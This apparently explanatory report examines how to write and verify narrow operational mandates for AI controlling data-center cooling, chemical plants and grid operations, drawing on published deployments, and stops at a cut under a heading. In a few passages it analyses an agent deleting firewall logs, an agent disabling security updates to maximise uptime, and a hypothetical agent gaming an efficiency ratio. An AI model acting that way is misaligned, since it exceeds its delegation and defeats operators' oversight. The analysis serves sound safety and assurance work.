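# Can a Narrow Operational Mandate Be Specified and Verified for AI That Runs Infrastructure?

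## What is an operational mandate, and what does an AI that runs infrastructure do?

An operational mandate is the written statement of what an AI system is to do in a plant or building. It sets out which equipment the AI may operate, what actions it may take, what limits it must stay within, what resources it may use and whose authority it acts under. Operators of cooling plants and chemical works have begun to let AI systems choose temperatures, flows and which machines run, and grid companies are trying out language models as aids in their control rooms. In each case the AI has a narrow job. Whether it does that job and nothing else depends partly on the AI and partly on the machinery around it, which is much older than AI and has its own ways of keeping a plant within limits.

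Engineers call that machinery operational technology, or OT. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The definition covers a refinery's control system and an office block's heating and ventilation network.

### The layers of plant control

Most such systems have control loops at their lowest level. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller (the refrigeration machine in a large cooling plant). A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the loop repeats. If the setpoint is 44°F and the water leaves at 46°F, the chiller increases its cooling until the water reaches 44°F,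 whether or not 44°F is a sensible setpoint.

The next layer up, supervisory control, sets the number. In most chiller plants, a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations turns machines on and off and passes setpoints down to the loops. Good rules are hard to write because the best settings change with the weather and the load, and because reducing one machine's power use can increase another's. For example, cooling towers, which shed the plant's heat outdoors, can send colder water to the chillers if their fans run harder, and the chillers then need less power. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared how a plant's rules and a learned controller handled this tradeoff. The rules held the tower's water temperature setting constant, while the learned controller tended to set it lower, and lower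 settings were associated with lower total power use.

The control room sits above the supervisory layer. Operators there watch the plant on screens, change setpoints and take over by hand when needed. A separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites commonly have one. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure there could not disable it, though NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate. This separation is valuable to anyone writing an AI's mandate, because a separate safety system should work whatever the AI does.

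AI can run at several of these layers. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, have mapped its uses onto the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that numbers the levels from field devices (0) up to business networks (4 and 5). Small pre-trained models already run inside some local controllers, where they detect anomalies or balance loads. Higher up, predictive models warn of wear and advise operators. The agencies place language models mostly in the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies want owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

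The layer alone does not determine how much freedom the AI has. The same setpoint can be a suggestion on an operator's screen or a command that takes effect immediately. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements: the AI acts without routine human involvement; it acts while a supervisor watches and can override it; it waits for approval before high-impact actions; or people set the goals and limits and the AI works within them. They expect real systems to combine these arrangements or switch between them. Most cases that matter for a narrow mandate are at the supervisory layer, where the AI chooses setpoints and conventional control loops track them.

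### Fixed-interface controllers and tool-using agents

What an AI could do wrong depends heavily on which actions it can take. Two designs differ so much in this respect that anyone making almost any claim about mandates needs to specify which design they mean.

A fixed-interface controller reads a fixed list of sensors and outputs a fixed list of control values. Luo and colleagues tested one in two buildings that took in 50 measurements every five minutes and produced 12 values. In one of the buildings, these included a temperature for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52°F, and the number of cooling towers to run, from one to three. The controller can't open a file, send a message or add an output. It is made up of neural networks that nobody can read as a set of rules, but a short table can list everything it controls and the values it can set.

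Its designers built it with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards actions that earn more. The reward here was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. Some developers train in simulation. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a Penn State team that built a virtual data center for its agent to practice in. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator, so they trained on records from the plant. They retrained every day on the latest data, which changed the controller slightly each time but left its interface the same.

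A tool-using agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, running code or issuing commands. The model receives a description of the situation, picks a tool, gets the result back as text and repeats the process until it judges the task done. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a publication by six government agencies, adds memory, planning and access privileges to this description, and emphasizes the ability to pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified.

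That ability is the reason to want such an agent in a plant. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor, and gave them each machine function as a tool. In one test, a stretch of belt stopped moving but commands to it still returned success. A coordinating agent worked out the fault and sent the plates round the other way in all ten runs, although the researchers had written no fault-handling logic. The same ability makes a mandate for such an agent hard to specify, because nobody had listed the detour in advance, and nobody could have listed the other things the agent might have tried. The researchers did filter the tool list before each step so that an agent could not, for example, inspect a plate it had not yet loaded. But the filter only removes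 actions that are physically impossible at that moment, and doesn't check whether the remaining ones are part of the agent's job.

Whether a system is a fixed-interface controller or an agent does not depend on the type of model it uses. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose temperature setpoints for an office in Yokohama, and the people working there applied them at the thermostats. This arrangement is close to a fixed-interface controller because the model only outputs numbers and a person applies them. The numbers can still be poor. In a preliminary trial, the team gave GPT-4 four imaginary rooms and a target of 22°C, and it called for more cooling in the room at 19°C than in the one at 23°C. Only about 30% of trials ranked the rooms consistently. Data-center cooling now has an agent version too, though so far only in simulation. In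 *Carbon-Aware RL-LLM Control for Energy-Efficient Liquid-Cooled HPC Data Centers*, Naug, Ghorbanpour and colleagues use eight language-model agents to run liquid cooling on a detailed simulation of the Frontier supercomputer.

### The parts of a mandate

Suppose an operator tells an AI to cut the energy used to cool a data center. The instruction doesn't say which machines the AI may control, how warm the servers may get, or whether it may move computing jobs to a cooler hour. A usable mandate has to specify at least seven things. The figures in the example are illustrative.

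| Part | What it settles | For the data-center AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the actions and resources are for | Cutting the energy that cooling uses, and nothing else |
| Equipment | Which machines are in scope | Three chillers, the cooling towers and the pumps; no servers |
| Actions | Which commands the AI may issue | Choosing water-temperature setpoints; turning chillers, towers and pumps on or off |
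| Limits | Bounds on commands and on plant conditions | Chilled-water setpoints from 42 to 52°F; air entering the servers never above 80°F |
| Resources | Data, computing, credentials and money | Read access to cooling sensors; one machine to run on; no internet |
| Authority | Who can change the mandate or stop the AI | Any shift operator can switch it off; only the chief engineer can widen a limit |
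| Expiry | When the mandate lapses | After six months, or sooner if anyone replaces a chiller or the AI model |

Part of an operational mandate already exists in practice. Luo and colleagues wrote a "facility configuration" for each building that listed the sensors the controller could read, the actions it could take, its objective and its constraints. The AI's authority also depended partly on a physical switch, which the building's operator had to flip before the plant would accept the AI's recommendations and could flip back at any time.

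Writing the limits was laborious. The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on plant conditions. Facility managers could tell at once whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to spell out every unacceptable one in mathematical form, and the constraints they wrote sometimes left no permitted action when taken together. Software can guarantee a limit on a command, such as "set this chiller no higher than 42°F", by discarding every command that breaks it. A limit on the plant, such as "this sensor must stay at or below 45°F", depends on weather, load and the delayed effects of earlier commands, so the controller could only predict whether it would hold.

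Resources and expiry matter much more for an agent with credentials than for a controller with 12 outputs, where they hardly come up. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organization checks the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and when an attacker later compromises a minor tool in its workflow, the attacker gains all of the agent's permissions. The habit of granting access once and not reviewing it is familiar from ordinary IT, and an expiry date forces a review.

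### Five kinds of assurance

After writing a mandate, the operator will want reasons to believe that the AI keeps to it. Five activities provide these reasons, and each addresses a different question.

- Specifying: what exactly is the AI to do, and what is it not to do?
- Verifying before use: does this AI, as built, have a stated property under the conditions it will meet? The strongest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in a stated range.
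- Gating at runtime: may this particular action go ahead now?
- Monitoring: does what the AI and the plant are doing look as it should?
- Auditing: can someone establish afterwards, from the records, what the AI did and on whose authority?

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that includes most of them. When a process plant develops a fault, a language model proposes a recovery step and a separate validator, the gate, examines it. Only accepted proposals reach the controllers. A rejected proposal goes back to the model with the reason, and if the model uses up a fixed number of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The validator may check only that the named valve exists and that the plant's rules allow the step, which takes little computation. That check misses a temperature setpoint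 that is in range but unreachable because the cooling is already at full power. Catching that error requires a simulation of the plant. For slow changes, a monitor compares the predicted course with the real one. The system logs every proposal with its context, the verdict and the outcome, so an auditor can review them. Whenever the language model changes, the engineers replay a set of recorded faults before accepting the new version. This replay is a form of testing, which is much weaker verification than proof. The whole design depends on the specification, because a validator can catch only what somebody has written into its rules or its simulation.

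### Staying within limits and serving a purpose

"The AI stays within its limits" and "the AI acts only for its purpose" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. If the data-center AI lets the servers overheat to save energy, it breaks a limit while acting for its purpose. If an agent keeps every temperature in range but runs an unrelated job on its one machine at night, that job is a side-activity. The agent respects every operating limit in the table but breaks the purpose restriction, the part of the mandate that defines what its actions and resources are for.

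ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The deletion was within the agent's permission (what the system will let it do) but outside its delegation (what its owners had assigned it to do). They also describe an agent with the goal of maximum uptime that turns off security updates because updates cause reboots. Without being given any extra task, this agent follows the wording of its goal to a result its owners did not want, which researchers call specification gaming.

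The same problem can arise in cooling. Data centers commonly report power usage effectiveness. This ratio measures the overhead of cooling and power delivery relative to the computing load (Cruzes, 2026, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*), and operators calculate it as total power divided by computing power. If a site's servers draw 1,000 kW and its overhead is 300 kW, the ratio is 1.30. If the site then adds 500 kW of pointless computation and its overhead rises to 400 kW, the ratio improves to about 1.27, even though the site draws 600 kW more. An agent whose stated goal was a lower ratio could do this without breaking any temperature limit if it could schedule computing jobs, but not if it could only control chillers, towers and pumps.

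A fixed interface therefore prevents most side-activities, but it does not reveal the purpose of each action. The controller that Luo and colleagues built chose an exploratory action 5% of the time, favoring actions with uncertain effects, to learn more about the plant. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 exploratory actions a day. The software screened them against the same limits as any other action. An exploratory action may use more energy than the best action the controller had identified, and it serves the controller's purpose only through what the controller learns from it.

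## What happened when AI was given direct control of cooling systems and chemical plants?

AI has directly controlled cooling in working data centers since 2017 and part of a chemical plant since 2022. Nearly all the publicly documented controllers have fixed interfaces, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that built or bought them. The most detailed account, a paper by Luo and colleagues on cooling two buildings, reports solid energy savings and a great deal of trouble in setting the limits correctly.

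### Google's data centers

Google's first system, built in 2016 with its AI laboratory, DeepMind, recommended cooling settings, and data-center operators decided whether to apply them. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticized that claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But applying its recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

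*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that an AI system was now directly controlling cooling in several of Google's data centers. Every five minutes, the system took in readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints, and sent it to the data center.

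Google lists eight safety mechanisms, which either keep the plant within its limits or remove the AI when something goes wrong. Two screen actions before they take effect. In the first, the AI estimates its own uncertainty and drops actions it has low confidence in. In the second, the cloud software checks the remaining actions against constraints the operators wrote, and the data center's local control system checks them again against its own constraints. Two more mechanisms operate while the AI is running. The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor watches for violations. The other four take control away from the AI. The system automatically switches to a neutral state after a violation, the transfer avoids sudden changes to the equipment, conventional rules are ready as a backup, and a human can override the AI at any time.

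Over the first nine months, energy savings per ton of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%, which Gamble and Gao credit to more training data. They measured the savings against the data centers' own past performance, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain. Running the AI and the old rules side by side would have been a stronger comparison. One operator was surprised to see the AI use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

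Google had deliberately given the AI narrower limits than the equipment required, accepting smaller savings as a result. It planned for these limits to "be expanded as the technology matures". A good record within narrow limits is a sensible reason to consider wider ones, but it is not evidence of how the AI will behave at settings it has never used.

### How the controller in the Trane experiments chose an action

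Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning is unclear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of the confirmed cases because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, say their reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to Google's. The label matters little for someone writing a mandate, because both systems predict the results of many possible actions, discard the actions that would break a limit and choose from the rest.

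Luo and colleagues state the problem as a constrained objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

Here π is the policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The reward r_t is the negative of the energy used in step t, and γ sets how much later steps count. The goal in the first part is therefore to find the policy that uses the least energy. The first constraint keeps every action a_t between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. The second constraint applies to the plant. For example, c_s might be the highest temperature that one sensor records over a period, and it must not exceed u.

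The controller works through the same steps every five minutes.

1. It generates candidate actions. Even a coarse grid of values for the 12 outputs gives around 10 million combinations. Applying the action constraints while building the list cuts it to about 100,000.
2. Ten neural networks evaluate each candidate. They have the same design but different random starting points. From the 50 sensor readings and the 12 proposed values, each network predicts energy use and the 24 plant conditions that have limits, looking 15 minutes ahead.
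3. The controller discards any candidate that looks likely to break a plant limit. It takes the average of the ten predictions and adds their standard deviation, which is large when the networks disagree. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. With a standard deviation of 0.3 the candidate survives, and with 0.6 it does not.
4. Among the survivors it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement.
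5. The building's own management system runs its safety checks on the chosen action and can change it before passing it to the equipment.

The team wrote rules by hand for one important decision, how many chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so anyone turning one off had to know that the others could carry the load for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The learned part of the system controlled everything else.

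### The savings

The two test sites were a university chiller plant that served several buildings and a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's leftover effects would not count for or against the other. It also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

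This is a much better comparison than Google's, and the real gain may be larger than measured, because engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the buildings for the AI. But neither test covered a full year. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves less to optimize. The 2026 survey describes the evidence as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

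Savings tend to be larger in simulation than under live control. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, report a 28% cut in electricity use compared with the existing control rules at an Australian university. That figure appears to come from a model of the plant rather than live control. The model's power curves are fitted to past data, and its pipes lose no heat.

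### Getting the limits right

Luo and colleagues drew up the 59 action constraints and 24 plant constraints with Trane and the facility managers before the tests began. Some were awkward to write. One capped a temperature using a formula with six other quantities, including live readings and values that the manager had chosen and might change later.

The list turned out to be too strict. When a five-minute cycle left no permitted action, the engineers had to trace which constraints conflicted and ask the managers which ones they really needed. The team also regularly compared the AI's choices with those of the old rules, and several times found that the old rules had taken an action the AI would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. At times both controllers broke the same written limits on plant conditions because the limits were too tight, so the team and Trane loosened them.

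If a building's existing controller runs it acceptably but breaks a written limit, the limit is probably wrong. The number of violations therefore depends on how well the limits were specified as well as on how the AI behaves. Here, the old controller gave the team a reason to loosen a limit without relying on the AI's performance. A plant with no earlier controller would lack that check, and loosening a limit just because the AI keeps breaking it could hide a real fault.

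The team could guarantee only the constraints on the AI's actions, so it considered using penalties for plant conditions, which would have let the AI exceed a limit slightly when the benefit outweighed the penalty. The managers did tolerate small violations, but the team found it very hard to get them to set specific penalties, such as how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify exceeding a limit by half a degree. It settled for a controller that would respect the plant limits if its predictions were correct, and made manual adjustments where they weren't. If the AI exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or found no permitted action, control automatically returned to the old rules. The developers and Trane could also disable the AI by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on before it could resume.

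### Testing the predictions

The controller depended on correct predictions of what each action would do. The first networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions took almost no account of the actions. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so weather and load explained nearly all the variation in the historical data, and a network could score well without modeling the effect of changing a setpoint. Such predictions give a controller almost no basis for choosing between actions.

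Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests for it. One test took a moment when the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F, moved the setpoint half a degree up or down, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. The team combined a few dozen tests like this into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, and sometimes accepted worse ordinary accuracy. It also trained on data from periods when the AI was in control, although it had about ten times as much data from periods when the old rules were.

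These tests are a good example of verification before use. They showed that the networks had learned specific relationships that the engineers knew to look for, but they could not cover relationships that nobody had thought to test.

Sensor drift caused a different problem. At one site, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, although the two measured nearly the same water. The main sensor had to read 45°F or below. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F, so the water was colder than necessary. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F.

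Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it was one if the chiller's sensor was at fault. But if the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same behavior would have sent out water at 47°F while every record showed compliance. The AI learns to keep the reading of the sensor named in the limit within bounds, whether or not that reading is accurate. A mandate to keep the supply water at or below 45°F therefore also has to specify which sensor counts and how often to calibrate it.

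### A distillation column in Japan

At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller works one layer lower than the cooling controllers, which choose setpoints for conventional loops to track. It directly moves two valves on a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The task is to keep the column's liquid level steady and the product pure while heating the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can quickly disrupt all of this. Conventional automation had failed at the task, and operators had been moving the valves by hand.

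The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs relatively few training trials. Yokogawa used the plant's design information to build a simulation and trained the controller in it. Engineers then checked the controller against past operating data, including how it behaved when problems occurred. Next, the controller proposed valve settings from live data and operators entered them by hand, so that experienced staff could judge them before the AI had any control. When the AI took over, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and had a plan for an AI malfunction.

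The AI controlled the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa (2022) and the plant's owner, JSR, reported that the product met its standards and that people essentially only had to monitor. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Stopping it was technically simple because the plant could go straight back to its normal control system. The calls suggest the operators were unsure they had the authority to stop it, which a written mandate should settle.

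The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year. In March 2023 the owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and 40% less steam use than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in this column, not steam use in the rest of the plant. It also compares the AI with the operators' earlier work, without the alternating days that made the Trane results convincing.

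Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the AI changed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In the later customer story, it says it revised the AI using data from the first run and began operating the new version in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. A change would matter because a record from two versions is weaker evidence for either one, and a mandate that expires when the model changes would have required a new approval that April.

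By the time of the customer story, the controller was a routine part of the plant. It kept the liquid within 5% of its target level, and the staff were refining the model, hoping to reach 2%. They also wanted to use the algorithm in the polymerization plant downstream, which they expected to be harder.

### Deployments reported in 2025 and 2026

Newer deployments use the same basic design in more places. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper, gives the most detailed results. The other results come from company announcements. Yokogawa (2025) describes several FKDPP controllers that together run a unit at a Saudi Aramco gas plant, which uses amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (2026) is by Benitez, an engineering director at the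 data-center operator Equinix. Another account comes from Phaidra (2026), a startup whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement. Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026) gives figures for a Honeywell control-room system that the petrochemical company Borouge has been testing.

| Site | What the AI controls | Reported result | Who reports it |
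|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial data center | Fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units | 14–21% less cooling energy, no limits broken in 2,000 hours of experiments | Zhan and colleagues, who built the system |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Removal of acidic gases | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power (initial results) | Yokogawa, the vendor |
| Equinix, Frankfurt and Singapore | Temperature and humidity of the airflow | 900 MWh a year saved in Frankfurt; power usage effectiveness 10% better in Singapore | Benitez, for the operator |
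| CoreWeave and NVIDIA computing clusters | Setpoints for liquid-cooling units | Temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller than with tuned conventional control | Phaidra, the vendor |
| Borouge petrochemical complex, Ruwais | Advice and some automated decisions in the control room | Potential efficiency gain of up to 20% | Indian Chemical News, on figures from Borouge's proof of concept |

The data-center controller from Zhan and colleagues has a larger interface than the Trane one. In a room with 11 cooling units it reads about 80 values and sets 22, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit. It also learned entirely from past operating records, without experimenting on the live plant. The main difference for a mandate is in how it represents temperature limits. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the reward subtracts a multiple of

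$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T-\rho}\right)$$

where T is the measured temperature and ρ is the safety threshold. Three degrees below the threshold this penalty is about 0.05, at the threshold it is 0.69, and three degrees above it is about 3.05. The reward also subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, because a fan at half speed uses only an eighth of the power. In this formula nothing forbids a hot aisle. It is simply expensive, and the weights that the designers chose decide how expensive. Luo and colleagues had found such weights too hard to get from managers. Zhan and colleagues report no violations, which suggests that their weights suited the conditions they met, though 2,000 clean hours are weak evidence about rare events.

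Phaidra's controller is designed for a newer problem, the sudden heat from large AI jobs. Thousands of chips heat up within seconds when a job starts, but a conventional controller reacts only once the coolant warms, three to five minutes late. Phaidra's AI monitors the electrical power going into the racks and adjusts the cooling before the heat reaches the sensors. The company says this cuts the delay to under ten seconds, and CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet. In the longer term, Phaidra plans to manage power, cooling and computing together, with operators redirecting spare power from the cooling system to the chips. If operators let the AI redirect that power itself, it will control more than cooling equipment, and the short list of actions that makes a cooling mandate easy to write will get longer.

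The limits of the Borouge system's job are less clear. Honeywell (2026) introduced it as a platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions, and Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms with Borouge pilot* (2026) reports that it can sometimes execute corrective actions itself. Borouge ran its proof of concept in live production and planned further demonstrations before deciding how widely to use the system. The 20% figure is an estimate of what the system might achieve, so it shouldn't be compared with the measured savings at other sites.

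### Tool-using agents and the untested question

Vendors now call many of these systems "agents", but the word gives little information about their design. Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili and Phaidra's cooling agents are reinforcement-learning controllers. Phaidra also sells a language-model assistant, Prism, which helps operators find and troubleshoot problems. *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026) presents Prism as a separate product from the specialized agents that optimize equipment. Benitez calls agentic control of physical systems "the next frontier" and says very few companies are doing it, despite a lot of talk.

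Published trials of language models that issue commands to process equipment are still small or simulated. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes physical experiments, but on laboratory rigs with simple, slow processes. It says that real deployment would need closer integration with industrial control systems and compliance with safety and cybersecurity standards, and that a closed commercial model may be unacceptable in a chemical plant, where auditability is "non-negotiable". *From Detection to Action* (2026) likewise calls extensive simulation and validation essential before AI-driven methods are used in process plants.

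The results in simulation are promising. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated acetone plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Without help, the plant stopped in 18 fault scenarios, at a cost of $399,000 compared with normal operation. When language-model agents diagnosed the faults and proposed actions, and a validator checked the proposals, the plant stopped in five to eight scenarios, and the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. The agents used small models such as GPT-5 nano and Mistral 7B, so stronger ones might do better.

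In all these cases the developers measured performance and, in the more careful reports, whether the plant stayed within its limits. None of the reported results measures side-activity. This gap is small for the cooling and distillation controllers because their fixed interfaces leave little room for it. If a cooling controller wasted much energy running its machines for another purpose, the measured savings would shrink, but small or harmless departures from its task would go unnoticed.

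The gap is larger for tool-using agents. The agents in *OperAItor* can retrieve information about the plant as well as propose actions, but the headline scores count only plant stops and money. An agent that prevented a stop but also retrieved records it didn't need would get the same score as one that prevented the stop and retrieved only what it needed.

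## How much control do power-grid operators give to AI?

The public record shows grid operators giving learned systems very little control. Most documented AI on the grid forecasts, reviews or advises, and most of the agents that act do so on simulated networks. Operators are generally willing to let machines act. Power grids have relied on automatic control for decades, and some of their most consequential actions happen without human involvement because no person could react in time.

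### Automation before machine learning

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line or transformer and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. It has milliseconds to do so, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) attributes that speed to predefined rules. The mandate of a simple overcurrent relay fits in one sentence: if the current exceeds a set value for a set time, open the breaker. An engineer can test the relay by feeding in a current and checking how it responds.

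Automatic generation control is slower and covers a wider area. Every few seconds it adjusts the output of selected generators so that supply keeps up with demand. It works from a single number, the area control error:

$$ACE = (P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{scheduled}}) - 10B\,(f_{\text{actual}} - f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

P is the power flowing out to neighboring areas and f is the grid's frequency. B is a negative constant, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area must help to correct the frequency. Suppose exports are exactly on schedule, B is −50, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60. The error is then −10 MW, which means the area is short of power, so the controller raises generation. The controller's mandate has to specify the number to push towards zero, the generators that take part, and how far and how fast each one's output may change.

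These mandates are easy to state because an engineer writes the rule and the device carries it out. But a device can follow its rule without serving the rule's purpose. During the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, a relay meant to isolate faults disconnected a heavily loaded line in Ohio that had no short circuit on it. High current and low voltage resembled a distant fault, so the relay acted as its settings required and helped spread the blackout. The rule was short enough for investigators to trace the mistake to a setting, which is much harder with a neural network.

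The 2024 review advises against using reinforcement learning for relay protection, since training can't cover every possible fault and the response may come too late. It also advises against the method for core dispatch, which means deciding how much the main power plants generate. Learned controllers may occasionally break a constraint, and conventional optimization gives firmer assurance that the constraints will be met.

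### Forecasts and advice

Elsewhere on the grid, a learned system can have one of four levels of authority: it can forecast, recommend an action, act once a person approves, or act directly. Even AI forecasting is far from universal. *AI for the Grid*, a report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators were skeptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to keep it advisory.

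Some AI forecasts influence how the grid runs even though the model issues no commands. A power line can carry more on a cool, windy day than on a hot, still one, and AI models now estimate that capacity from detailed weather data. Operators can then raise or lower the line's limit to match. An error in the forecast can lead them to set the limit too high, and every other control on the grid relies on that limit.

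The most detailed example from 2026 of AI that advises operators is in California. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a set of agents that the state's grid operator, CAISO, uses to review planned outages. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the agents with CAISO. Owners of power plants and lines need permission to take equipment out of service, and CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day. Reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours for each day of outages. One agent analyzes the next day's requests overnight and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts. The system processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes.

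None of the functions Khuhro describes operates a switch or changes a generator's output, and human reviewers keep the final say. But if the overnight report flags 30 requests out of 500, reviewers will probably focus on those 30 and may give little attention to a dangerous combination among the other 470. When someone at the conference panel Khuhro recounts asked how to test for missed events, the panelists sensibly recommended comparing the AI with classical methods, validating each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defense. Khuhro gives processing times but no miss rate, and doesn't say how often reviewers overrule the agents. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers are checking the agents' work or mostly accepting it.

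The best-known American research project of this kind is eGridGPT, a control-room assistant that Choi, Jain and colleagues developed at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, 2024). The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centers, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. eGridGPT combines a language model with other software agents and a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. Its proposed uses include matching alarms to possible responses and estimating the state of parts of the grid that have few sensors. The second use needs care in a mandate, because the AI would be supplying some of the information on which operators base their decisions.

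By June 2026 the project had an alarm tool that runs on local computers. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) gives AI the job of guiding operators in real time and taking over repetitive tasks. Choi also lists several obstacles. AI outputs are probabilistic, while grids obey physical laws. Training data may lack extreme events, and confidentiality agreements restrict access to much of the data that developers would need. Utilities' cybersecurity rules also prevent them from using the cloud. Choi also asks whether an AI should have to meet the certification standards for human operators.

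NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* (the laboratory now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI) describes agents that set up a grid study, run the simulations, check the results and summarize them. Human experts review the assumptions, validate the outputs and approve any decision. But the laboratory expects generative models to eventually provide "predictive online control", so it does not regard AI's role as permanently advisory.

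An agent that only runs studies has a much simpler mandate than one that operates equipment. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), for example, a user can ask an agent to add 100 MW of load at one point on a 10,000-node test grid and report whether the result is feasible. The software applies the agent's commands to a copy of the grid model, so the agent's mistakes can't affect customers unless someone acts on its answer.

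### The Genesis Mission

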